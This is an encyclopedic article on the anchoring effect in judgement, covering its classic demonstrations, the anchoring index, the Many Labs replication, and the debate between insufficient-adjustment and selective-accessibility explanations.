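# Anchoring effects on estimates and performance

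## The anchoring effect and how it is measured

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they considered beforehand, called the anchor, even when it has no bearing on the answer. People who are first asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 70 miles will, on average, guess a shorter length than people who are asked about 2,000 miles. Psychologists have studied the effect for about half a century, first with general-knowledge questions and later with prices, court sentences, negotiations and people's forecasts of their own work. The effect on general-knowledge questions is about as well established as any finding in experimental psychology, but researchers still disagree about what causes anchoring and how strong it is outside the laboratory.

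Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a bulletin of the Oregon Research Institute, described the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They asked people to estimate several percentages, including the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to obtain a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether that number was too high or too low, then moved up or down from it to reach their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in groups that received 10 and 45% in groups that received 65. Tversky and Kahneman reported that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, but they gave no figures. Later accounts add that the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65. The participants did not know this and had no obvious reason to connect the number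 with the United Nations.

The instructions told people to start from the number on the wheel and move away from it, so the experiment had one theory of anchoring built into it and could not show that people reason this way without being told to. The published medians also do not include a group that answered without a wheel, so the 20-point gap shows that the numbers moved the estimates, but not whether 10 lowered them, 65 raised them, or both.

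The version that most later researchers cite is *Judgment under Uncertainty*, published in *Science* in September 1974. It presented adjustment from an anchor as one of three heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that people use when they judge uncertain things. The other two were representativeness (judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles that class) and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). The article described all three as economical and usually effective, but prone to systematic and predictable errors.

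The idea had precedents in studies of weight judgment and gambling. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), Sherif, Taub and Hovland had students lift weights of 55 to 141 grams and rate each on a six-point scale. A reference weight equal to the heaviest in the series drew the ratings toward it, while much heavier reference weights pushed the ratings away. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people who put a price on a bet start with the amount they could win and adjust it downward to allow for the bet's other features.

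### The standard task

The word "anchoring" is used for a procedure, a result and an explanation, and treating these as the same thing causes much confusion. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review chapter, distinguishes the three. In an anchoring procedure, people are given a conspicuous but uninformative number before they make a numerical judgement. The anchoring effect is a final judgement that lies too close to that number. "Anchoring and adjustment" is a theory about the mental process that leads from the procedure to the effect. An experiment can demonstrate the effect without showing that this theory is correct.

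Most experiments keep the two steps of the wheel study but drop the instruction to move up or down from the anchor. To study estimates of the length of the Mississippi, for example, an experimenter picks a low and a high anchor, say 70 and 2,000 miles, and randomly assigns each participant to one of them. Participants first answer a comparative question, which asks whether the river is longer or shorter than their anchor. They then answer an absolute question, "How long is the Mississippi?", which is worded the same for both groups. The comparative question mainly serves to make people attend to the anchor and compare it with the quantity they have to estimate. The data are the answers to the absolute question. Because the anchors were assigned at random, a difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the anchors.

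Careful versions of the experiment add a calibration group, which answers only the absolute question. Its answers show what people guess without an anchor, so experimenters can measure the effects of the low and high anchors separately. Experimenters also use these answers to choose the anchors, typically setting them one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers scatter around their mean) above and below the group's mean, according to the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*. Anchoring shows up in smaller groups than most findings in psychology do. According to the same chapter, 20 participants are enough for a classroom demonstration if each person answers several questions, some with high anchors and some with low ones.

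Chapman and Johnson give two reasons for using anchors that carry no information. First, if people agree that a number is irrelevant and their estimates still follow it, nobody can defend the shift as a sensible use of evidence. Second, an arbitrary number guards against the possibility that participants assume the experimenter mentioned the figure because it is relevant to the answer. To rule this out, one demonstration they describe had people consider a number constructed from their own phone numbers before estimating the year of Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe.

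Anchors also differ in where they come from, which matters for theories of anchoring. In the wheel study and the standard task, the anchor is experimenter-provided, usually in the wording of the question. Anchors can also be self-generated. Chapman and Johnson imagine someone who inherits an antique chair and remembers the price of a very similar one, in slightly better condition, at a local dealer. The heir recalls this price unaided and knows that it is close to the right value but too high. In an earlier multiplication task by Tversky and Kahneman, people similarly started from the result of their own first few steps of computation.

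An incidental anchor is a number that people see without being asked to compare anything with it, such as the number on a player's shirt. The evidence that incidental anchors affect estimates is less robust. Chapman and Johnson report an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people who worked through five pages of computations with large numbers afterwards gave higher estimates of the incidence of cancer than people who had seen no anchor. One page of the same computations had no effect. Anchoring does not seem to require a comparative question, but without one, something else has to draw people's attention strongly to the number.

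### The anchoring index

The early demonstrations showed that anchors moved estimates, but gave no way to measure how far or to compare the effect across questions. Jacowitz and Kahneman set out to provide such a measure in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They recruited 156 introductory psychology students at the University of California, Berkeley, and chose 15 quantities that the students would know only vaguely, such as the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago and the number of babies born each day in the United States. A calibration group only estimated the quantities. Students given either of two other questionnaires answered a comparative question before each estimate, then said how confident they were in their answer.

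Jacowitz and Kahneman took the anchors from the calibration group's own answers. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile and the high anchor at the 85th, so about 15% of the unanchored Berkeley students had guessed below the low anchor and about 15% above the high one. The low anchor for the length of the Mississippi was 70 miles, which gives some idea of how little the participants knew about one of the longest rivers in the world.

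The percentile rule and the textbook rule of one standard deviation would give nearly the same values if guesses followed a bell-shaped curve, because one standard deviation either side of the mean falls at about the 16th and 84th percentiles. But when people guess populations and distances, a few write down enormous numbers. These inflate the mean and the standard deviation, and a point one standard deviation below the mean may even be negative. Percentiles avoid this problem. They also let an experimenter pool results from all 15 questions, because a guess in miles and a guess in feet have no common scale, but each has a rank among the calibration group's guesses.

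The measure that caught on is simpler still. The anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' median estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median of high-anchor group − median of low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For the Mississippi, the calibration group's median was 800 miles. The median was 300 miles among students who had first considered 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who had first considered 2,000. The medians are 1,200 miles apart and the anchors 1,930, so the index is 1,200 ÷ 1,930, or about 0.62.

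The calibration median of 800 miles allows the same division for each anchor separately. The low anchor was 730 miles below that median and lowered the median estimate by 500 miles, or 0.68 of the distance. The high anchor was 1,200 miles above it and raised the median estimate by 700 miles, or 0.58 of the distance. Both anchors therefore affected estimates, which the wheel study could not establish. For comparison, the medians from the wheel study give an index of 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

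The index measures how strongly anchors pull estimates, not how much error they cause. The Mississippi is about 2,300 miles long, so the group that saw the high anchor came closer to the true length than the group that saw no anchor. Anchors make estimates worse when they are far above or far below the true value. This is often, but not always, the case when an experimenter sets them at the extremes of what people guess.

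In another item, the high anchor for the population of Chicago was 5 million, and the median estimate in the high-anchor group was 5.05 million. More than half of that group therefore put the population above 5 million, compared with only about 15% of unanchored students. The comparative question thus affected how people judged the anchor itself, because a majority thought it was too low when most would otherwise have thought it too high.

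The index can be hard to compare across studies because its value depends on the anchors the experimenter chose. A very extreme anchor enlarges the denominator even if estimates barely move any further. When Chapman and Johnson asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery, anchors up to 28 times the lottery's expected value still shifted the prices, but by a smaller proportion. The index also measures anchoring only in groups, because each person sees one anchor per question and nobody can know what that person would have answered after the other one.

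The anchoring effect is robust in group averages but hard to measure in individuals. Researchers have nonetheless tried to score each person's susceptibility, usually by combining their results on a set of questions. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, gathered more than 50,000 anchored estimates to check such scores and found them unreliable. An unreliable score does not rank people in the same order when the measurement is repeated, so it is of little use for asking whether, say, intelligent or agreeable people anchor less.

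### The Many Labs replication

By the early 2010s, psychologists were worried about how many published findings would replicate. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the first Many Labs project, which repeated 13 effects, including anchoring, at many sites with one computer-based protocol. The project tested 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from other countries. Twenty-seven samples were tested in laboratories and nine online. The four anchoring items came from Jacowitz and Kahneman, and participants estimated the number of babies born per day in the United States, the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago, and the distance from San Francisco to New York.

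The only change to the procedure in 2014 was that participants read a true statement before giving their estimate, instead of answering a comparative question as the students had in 1995. For example, one group read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, and the other that it is lower than 45,500 feet. Participants in countries that use the metric system saw converted and rounded figures. The table compares the results with those of 1995. The "share of anchor gap" is the anchoring index for 1995 and the same ratio calculated from means for 2014, because the 1995 figures are medians and the 2014 figures are group means.

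| Quantity | Anchors | 1995 medians, low and high group | Share of anchor gap, 1995 | 2014 means, low and high group | Share of anchor gap, 2014 | Effect size d, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 1,000 and 40,000 | 0.78 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest, feet | 2,000 and 45,500 | 8,000 and 42,550 | 0.79 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
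| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 600,000 and 5.05 million | 0.93 | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York, miles | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,600 and 4,000 | 0.31 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

On each item the two groups ended up closer together than in 1995. Yet Klein and colleagues list the original effect size as 0.93, well below all four values in the last column, and count anchoring among the effects that the original studies underestimated. Both can be true because the gap between the groups and the effect size measure different things.

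The standardised effect size d measures how clearly two groups separate. It is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of individual answers within the groups. If answers follow a bell-shaped curve, a d of 0.93 means that the average person in the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than about 82% of the low-anchor group. At a d of 2.42, the figure is about 99%. Because d depends on the spread as well as the raw shift, a modest shift among people who give similar answers can produce a larger d than a big shift among people whose answers vary widely. On the Everest item in 2014, the means were 22,700 feet apart and d was 2.23, which implies a spread of about 10,000 feet. If the spread in 1995 had been 35,000 feet, that year's larger shift of 34,550 feet would have produced a d of only about 1.

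There are two reasons to suspect that the answers were less scattered in 2014. First, the new wording ruled out many wild answers. A participant who has read that Chicago has fewer than 5 million inhabitants cannot sensibly answer 8 million, whereas more than half of the high-anchor group in 1995 gave estimates above 5 million. Such a ceiling lowers the high-anchor group's mean and narrows its spread, so it would shrink the raw shift and could also raise d. Second, Klein and colleagues report that some tasks, anchoring above all, produced highly erratic distributions, which led them to revise their planned analysis. Their anchoring results use between 5,284 and 5,627 answers per item, while a simple rating question in the same session yielded 6,330. If the missing answers were mostly extreme, as seems likely, excluding them also reduced the spread.

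The 0.93 is a poor basis for comparison. Jacowitz and Kahneman did not publish enough detail to calculate d for a single item, so Klein and colleagues used the correlation between the anchor a student saw and the estimate the student gave, averaged over all 15 questions, and converted it to d. A d of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. The original study had a different design, and its average includes 11 questions that Klein and colleagues did not repeat in 2014. The four they did repeat were not necessarily typical, since three of them have an index of 0.78 or more in the original data. The effect sizes therefore cannot show whether anchoring became stronger or weaker between the two studies. The raw shifts are a better guide, and they suggest a somewhat weaker effect under the new wording, although means and medians are not quite comparable either.

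The replication leaves little doubt that the effect exists. All 36 samples showed a statistically significant shift in the expected direction on all four items. In the same project, two other effects failed to appear, both involving claims that briefly seeing a flag or a banknote would change people's political attitudes. The size of the anchoring effect varied between samples by more than chance would produce, most of all on the Chicago item. Whether a sample was American or foreign, or tested in a laboratory or at home, explained at most about 2% of the variation in answers. Klein and colleagues suggest that samples may have differed in how much people knew about Everest, Chicago or the width of the United States.

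The project sampled people widely, but its precise estimates cover only four questions, all about facts that participants could have looked up and mostly did not know. It also changed the wording of the standard task, so it did not test that task. The statement that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet is true and informative, so a person who had been about to guess 60,000 should revise the estimate.

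If participants had only revised their guesses in this sensible way, the anchors should have moved estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose that without an anchor they would have guessed much as the Berkeley calibration group did, and that they used the statement only to rule out impossible answers. Reading that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet would then remove the lowest 15% of guesses, leaving a median at about the 58th percentile of unanchored guesses. Reading that it is lower than 45,500 feet would remove the highest 15%, leaving a median at about the 42nd percentile. The group that read the low figure would therefore give higher estimates than the group that read the high one, but its estimates were 22,700 feet lower on average.

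## Insufficient adjustment from a starting value

The oldest explanation of the anchoring effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman, who proposed that people start from an initial value, adjust it in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. Their answers therefore stay too close to the initial value, so people who start from different values give different answers.

Tversky and Kahneman thought this habit was general, and they used it to explain errors in tasks where nobody supplies an anchor. In one experiment, two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Few people can finish the multiplication in five seconds, so Tversky and Kahneman expected the students to work out the first few steps from left to right and extrapolate from there. A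 student who multiplies the first four numbers gets 24 in the ascending order and 1,680 in the descending one. If students then adjust too little, both groups should guess too low, and the ascending group should guess lower. The median estimate was 512 in the ascending group and 2,250 in the descending group, while the correct answer is 40,320.

The underestimation alone is weak evidence of insufficient adjustment, because people may have a poor sense of how fast products grow. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, because one median was more than four times the other even though both groups judged the same eight numbers. But the medians do not show where the students stopped multiplying, or whether they adjusted from there in small steps or all at once.

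The second application concerns bets on compound events. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance of seven reds is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about .48, so the first bet is slightly better, but most people chose the second. Most also preferred the first bet to one on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, although the chance of that is about .52. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little, moving down from .90 but not as far as .48, and up from .10 but not as far as .52.

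The same reasoning applies to plans and risks. A project succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so people who start from the high chance that each stage succeeds will be too optimistic about the whole project. If there are seven stages, each with a 90% chance of success, the project is more likely to fail than to succeed. A nuclear reactor malfunctions if any essential component fails, so people who start from the tiny chance that each component fails will underestimate the danger.

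Tversky and Kahneman also used the account to explain overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value of some quantity, they should miss that value 2% of the time if they judge their own knowledge correctly. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people missed it about 30% of the time. Sophisticated participants made the same error, and scoring rules that rewarded well-judged ranges did not remove it. According to the adjustment account, people start from their best single guess and adjust too little in each direction, so their ranges are too narrow.

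To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to consider 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and for each one to name a figure that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high, or a 90% chance of being too low. A second group did the reverse, stating the odds for the first group's median figures. Without bias, the second group should have answered 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, but their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people who state odds start from even odds and adjust too little. Compared with the true values, the first group's answers were overconfident and the second group's were too cautious.

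This is the most impressive of the applications, because the same account explains two opposite errors by assuming different starting points. In every case, though, Tversky and Kahneman inferred the starting point from the form of the task and did not observe anyone starting at .90, or at even odds, and adjusting from there.

### Doubts about whether people adjust at all

If adjustment takes effort, people who care more about being right should move further from the anchor. For decades, experimenters who paid participants for accuracy did not find this effect. The wheel study was an early example, and Chapman and Johnson concluded in a later version of their review that incentives do little or nothing to reduce anchoring.

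Strack and Mussweiler (1997) also raised a logical objection. In one version of the account, people adjust from the anchor until they reach the nearest value they would accept. They would therefore adjust only from anchors outside their acceptable range, but anchors that seem as plausible as the true value also shift estimates. Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that the comparative question brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. By the end of the 1990s, many researchers had concluded that people do not adjust from anchors.

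### Self-generated anchors

In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich accepted that there was little evidence of adjustment in the standard task, but argued that people do adjust from anchors they supply themselves. An American asked when George Washington became president may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, realise that the answer must be later, and count forward. Many people asked for the freezing point of vodka think of water, which freezes at 32 °F, and go down from there. Other questions in this research work the same way, with nine months as the starting point for an elephant's pregnancy and 365 days for the time Mars takes to orbit the sun. In each case the person knows that the starting value is wrong and usually knows which way to adjust, whereas a number from an experimenter gives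 no such guidance.

In the first of Epley and Gilovich's three studies, participants explained how they had reached their answers, and they mentioned adjusting only when the anchor was self-generated. In the other two, participants nodded or shook their heads while answering. The researchers expected nodding to make people more willing to accept a value and head-shaking to make them more willing to reject it. Participants who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor, again only when it was self-generated. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich showed that these adjustments fall short. People who started from different values reached different answers, and those answers were closer to the starting values than the correct answers were.

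Epley and Gilovich described adjustment as a repeated test. A person checks whether the current value is plausible and, if it isn't, moves further from the starting value until reaching one that is. This adjustment falls short because people usually find a whole range of values plausible. Suppose someone thinks vodka might freeze anywhere between −20 °F and 10 °F. Adjusting down from 32 °F, this person would stop at 10 °F, although the middle of the range is −5 °F. Adjusting up from −40 °F, the same person would stop at −20 °F. The idea that people stop just inside the plausible range was older. Wilson, Houston and colleagues traced it to work by Quattrone and colleagues in 1984.

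Epley and Gilovich (2006) found in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that estimates lay in the half of the plausible range nearer the anchor when people generated the anchor themselves, but not when an experimenter supplied it. A second set of experiments suggested that people stop at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to look for a better one. Consistent with this, in the two researchers' work between 2001 and 2006, anything that made people think harder, such as payment for accuracy, a warning about anchoring or a personal taste for effortful thought, seemed to increase adjustment from self-generated anchors, and alcohol seemed to reduce it. None of these made a difference with experimenter-provided anchors.

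People may also stop adjusting early because they avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes this explanation, in which what feels extreme depends on the distances people have just been thinking about. In one of its experiments, people first considered whether an outcome would fall within a certain distance of the anchor, and they adjusted less when that distance was smaller. If the explanation is right, a person might stop well before the edge of the plausible range.

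Most researchers came to accept that insufficient adjustment explained the effect of self-generated anchors, while selective accessibility explained the effect of experimenter-provided ones. The strongest evidence for this apparent split was that payment increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from experimenter-provided ones.

### When motivated people move further

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered another interpretation of that evidence. Suppose someone considers whether a buffalo has more or fewer than 500,000 hairs and then estimates 520,000. Offering money for accuracy gives this person a reason to reconsider but not to go higher, because the true number may well be below 500,000. The person may keep the estimate or even move it back toward the anchor. Payment should increase the distance from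 the anchor only when people know whether to adjust up or down, and they don't know this for most anchors that experimenters provide.

Their first study tested whether people without that knowledge worry about having gone too far. They asked 179 students to estimate the distance from Detroit to Phoenix and the population of Colorado, with anchors of 1,200 miles and 10 million people. Some students answered the usual comparative question, and others were told whether the true value was above or below the anchor. Afterwards, all of them said whether their estimate was more likely to be too high or too low. Among students who had answered the usual question, only 27% for the distance and 31% for the population thought they had moved too little from the anchor. Among those told the direction, 51% and 48% thought so.

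In the second study, students answered ten questions, and some could win $100 for the most accurate set of answers. When students knew whether the true answer was above or below the anchor, the prize moved their estimates further from the anchor and reduced the anchoring index on all ten questions. It had no detectable effect when they did not know. The experiment also compared the wordings used in the 1995 study and the Many Labs project, in one sample and with the same anchors. The index averaged 0.51 after the 1995 study's comparative question and 0.32 after Many Labs' true statement about the direction, which supports the suspicion that the change of wording made the Many Labs shifts smaller.

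People can also infer which way to adjust when an anchor is implausible. In a third study, 127 students answered eight questions and could then revise their answers, with a gift certificate at stake. Some anchors were plausible, such as 1995 for the first broadcast of the sitcom *Seinfeld* (it was 1989), and others were implausible, such as 2005. When revising, students moved their answers 0.26 standard deviations further from the implausible anchors and 0.07 standard deviations back toward the plausible ones.

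Simmons and colleagues tested two questions that shared a self-generated anchor. Some participants estimated the highest body temperature ever recorded in a human, and others estimated the average body temperature of a bobcat. The researchers expected both groups to start from normal human temperature, 98.6 °F, and analysed only the 225 people who said that they had. People know that a record fever is above normal, but few know whether bobcats are warmer or cooler than humans. When a prize was at stake, the fever group revised their estimates away from the starting point by 0.24 standard deviations, while the bobcat group revised theirs back toward it by 0.21. The prize therefore did not move the bobcat group further from a self-generated anchor, a result that researchers had associated with anchors provided by experimenters.

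Simmons and colleagues concluded that people adjust from both kinds of anchor, and that selective accessibility may operate at the same time. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies. In the second study, the critical result only just reached conventional statistical significance. In the *Seinfeld* and bobcat studies, participants saw their own earlier answer and were invited to change it, which is almost an instruction to adjust. The study that avoided this problem had only 57 participants, and its separate comparisons for implausible and plausible anchors were borderline. But the argument about direction holds regardless of these data. People who have no idea which way to go may not move further when paid, even if they are adjusting.

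### The replications of Epley and Gilovich

Simmons and colleagues did not dispute that harder thinking increases adjustment from self-generated anchors when people know which direction to adjust. Smith and Norris (2019) challenged that finding in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, which repeated an experiment Epley and Gilovich had published in 2005. In the original, 48 people in a large Boston-area train station answered six questions with self-generated anchors and six with experimenter-provided ones. Those who had read a warning about anchoring adjusted further from the self-generated anchors.

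Smith and Norris used the same questions and a warning not to rely too much on the first number that came to mind, with the example of an estate agent who might be misled by the price of the last house she had assessed. They tested 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents in person. The warning slightly increased adjustment from self-generated anchors in one sample, had no effect in another and decreased adjustment in the third. Across all three samples, with about twelve times as many people as the original experiment, it made no reliable difference. An experiment with 48 people can detect only a large effect, so a positive result is quite likely to be an overestimate or a fluke.

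Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three replications with 657 people in total. They tested the warning and two other factors that should affect how hard people think. These were cognitive load, which means giving people a second mental task at the same time, and need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Estimates still moved reliably toward the anchors, and none of the three factors changed the size of the effect with either kind of anchor. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a further attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) to replicate the 2006 paper. They also found evidence against an effect of forewarning.

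The effect of cognitive load is less settled. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered project with 1,968 people, found that load increased anchoring. But the project used experimenter-provided anchors, and under Epley and Gilovich's account, load should not matter for those. Neither result supports the original pattern.

### A formula with time in it

If people move away from the anchor step by step, anyone who has to answer early should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula with four quantities: the time t since the person began to adjust, the length of the pause between steps, the size of each step, and the number of steps the person takes before stopping.

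adjustment(t) = floor(t ÷ pause) × step size, as long as t is less than number of steps × pause

adjustment(t) = number of steps × step size, from then on

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, so the estimate stays the same during a pause and then jumps. For example, a person might start from an anchor of 100 and move upward in six steps of 10, pausing one second before each. After three seconds the adjustment is 3 × 10, and the estimate is 130. After 3.9 seconds it is still 130. From six seconds on it is 160, however long the person thinks.

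A second person starts from 300 and moves down in the same way. After three seconds this person has reached 270, and the two estimates are 140 apart. From six seconds on they are 160 and 240, which is 80 apart. The anchors are 200 apart, so the anchoring index falls from 0.70 to 0.40 as the time allowed rises from three seconds to six. Röseler and colleagues set out to test this prediction that less time should lead to more anchoring.

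The formula simplifies Epley and Gilovich's loop by replacing the test of plausibility with a fixed number of equal steps. Röseler and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people reported every step of a price negotiation, and found that the steps became smaller as people went on. That does not affect the prediction about time, which only requires that people keep moving in one direction.

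Earlier experiments on time pressure had given mixed results, and in none of them had the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total. All four used anchors provided by the experimenters and offered no reward for accuracy.

| Task | People | Time allowed | Did estimates move toward the anchors? | Did less time strengthen the effect? |
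|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | Two minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes | No |
| Distances between European cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question | No, they moved away | No |
| Number of letters in a grid, with a choice of two answers | 60 | One second, or no limit | No | No |
| Three questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman | 368 | Seven seconds per question, or no limit | Yes | No |

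In the river study, the anchors were half or twice the true length, and the main analysis used the first six rivers. The time limit cut the median duration of the task from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates after high anchors were on average 1,629 km longer than estimates after low anchors under time pressure, and 1,507 km longer without it. This 122 km difference is in the predicted direction but is tiny compared with the variation between people (d = 0.09). In the study with Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, people took about 4 seconds on average to answer under time pressure and about 10 without it, and the anchors influenced both groups equally.

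Röseler and colleagues combined the four studies and estimated the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring at r = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Even the upper end of that interval corresponds to a d of less than 0.2, which is small by the usual standards and very small compared with the anchoring effect itself.

The two middle studies are harder to interpret because anchoring disappeared. Röseler and colleagues had changed how people answered, since typing a four-digit number takes too long with a four-second limit. In the city study, people clicked on a line running from 0 to 1,300 km, and their estimates overshot. For cities 411 km apart, people given 22 seconds estimated 650 km on average after a low anchor and 444 km after a high one. Across all the cities, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered estimates by about 56 km.

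Röseler and colleagues compare this with contrast effects in perception, where a nearby value pushes judgements away. A simpler possible explanation is that people clicked near the middle of the range the anchor left open. Each anchor came as a hint that the distance was more or less than a given figure, which visibly ruled out part of a line with fixed ends. Clicking near the middle of the rest would produce higher answers after low anchors than after high ones. The Many Labs participants, who had to produce a number with no scale in front of them, failed to use their hints in this sensible way.

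In the letter study, people saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds and chose between the true number of b's and a wrong number. When there was an anchor, the wrong number was on the same side of the true number as the anchor, so anchoring should have led people to choose it more often. They did so slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Röseler and colleagues had recruited only 60 of the 100 people they had planned for. These two studies are weak tests of how time affects anchoring, because neither found a significant anchoring effect for time to strengthen. The evidence against the time prediction comes mainly from the rivers and from Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions.

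Röseler and colleagues acknowledge several other limits, including that the theory does not specify how long a step takes. If the pause in the example above were a twentieth of a second, all six steps would take 0.3 seconds, and a time limit of several seconds would have no effect. They think such short steps are unlikely because people can describe their steps when researchers ask. In some of those studies, however, researchers told participants to move in one direction, so their descriptions do not show what people do without such instructions.

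Time pressure may also make people adjust faster without making them stop earlier. In the formula, halving the pause lets the person who starts from 100 reach 160 in three seconds. In the last study, Röseler and colleagues had to exclude 52 people who did not answer in time. These may well have been the people the limit would have cut off while they were still adjusting, so excluding them could have hidden an effect.

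### What is left of the account

Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the model is wrong, but they propose keeping adjustment and dropping the assumption that people move in only one direction. The person who starts from 100 might go to 130 and then 160, decide that this is too far, return to 140 and settle on 150. More time would allow more moves without taking the person any further from the anchor. The same idea could explain why cognitive load and need for cognition made no difference in the replications, if they change how many moves people make but not where they end up. It also fits Simmons and colleagues' observation that people with a chance of a prize revised their estimates back toward the anchor.

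A back-and-forth model can fit almost any result because it has no rule for when people change direction. The one-way model was useful because it made a prediction that could fail. Until the back-and-forth model has such a rule, finding no effect of time is not evidence for it.

There is now strong evidence that people do not adjust from experimenter-provided anchors in a slow, one-way movement that a time limit of seconds or minutes would interrupt. Studies with much larger samples than the one behind the original forewarning result have also failed to show that warnings and a taste for thinking increase adjustment from self-generated anchors. These failures leave much less reason to think that the two kinds of anchor work through different mechanisms.

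These results do not affect other parts of the account. The time-pressure studies did not use self-generated anchors, so a person who counts forward from 1776 may still do so one year at a time. None of the replications varied payment, so they do not challenge the finding that a prize moves people further when they know which way to adjust, though that finding has the weaknesses already mentioned. The difference between estimates for the ascending and descending products does not depend on any particular theory of how people get from the first few steps to an answer.

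The idea that people stop at the near edge of the plausible range has also survived, mostly because it has not been tested. Both replications of the 2006 paper in the FORRT atlas concern the conditions that were supposed to increase or reduce adjustment, not the stopping point. The idea also does not require slow steps. Someone who thinks that vodka freezes between −20 °F and 10 °F could go from 32 °F to 10 °F in a single step, and a time limit would then make no difference. One later theory treats stopping early as a reasonable way to save time and effort. However, the idea still faces Strack and Mussweiler's objection that stopping at the edge cannot explain why an anchor already inside the plausible range has an effect.

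## Selective recall of facts that fit the anchor

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler sought to explain why even plausible anchors shift estimates by examining how people answer the comparative question that comes before the estimate. They called their explanation selective accessibility.

On this account, people asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles test whether it could be 3,000 miles long by looking for facts that would fit, such as that the river crosses the United States from north to south. People asked about 200 miles may think only of the stretch that crosses Louisiana. When they are then asked how long the river is, these facts are still easy to recall, or "accessible", and people base their estimates on what comes to mind most easily.

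Both steps rest on older findings. People often test an idea by looking for things that would be true if it were right. Thinking about one thing also makes related things easier to recall for a while, an effect psychologists call semantic priming. This can distort an estimate even when the person doesn't believe the anchor and every fact they recall is true, because the facts are a lopsided sample. Strack and Mussweiler added that people may not suspect these facts because they supply them themselves, which would explain why anchoring is so hard to correct.

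Under this account, an anchor should not affect people who know the length of the Mississippi, because they have no need to search their memory. People asked whether the river is longer than 25,000 miles can answer from what they know about rivers in general, without recalling anything about the Mississippi. Strack and Mussweiler still allowed some role for adjustment with such absurd anchors. Their later chapter with Birte Englich, *Anchoring effect*, suggests that people may adjust from an absurd anchor to a more reasonable value and then compare the quantity with that value.

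### The shift in the comparative answer

In the 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, most students who saw the high anchor for Chicago's population judged that anchor too low. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, took such results as evidence against adjustment, because the students made this judgment before giving any estimate, so they could not yet have adjusted one too little.

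Grau and Bohner found the same shift in *Anchoring Revisited* (2014), with 106 students and 25 questions. The anchors were one standard deviation from the average unanchored guess, so about 16% of answers should have fallen beyond the anchor, but 27% did. In a second study with 78 students, 33% did. The argument against adjustment is not conclusive, because a person may form a rough private estimate to answer "higher" or "lower", and could reach it by adjusting from the anchor. But the shift does show that anchoring begins during the comparison, as selective accessibility predicts.

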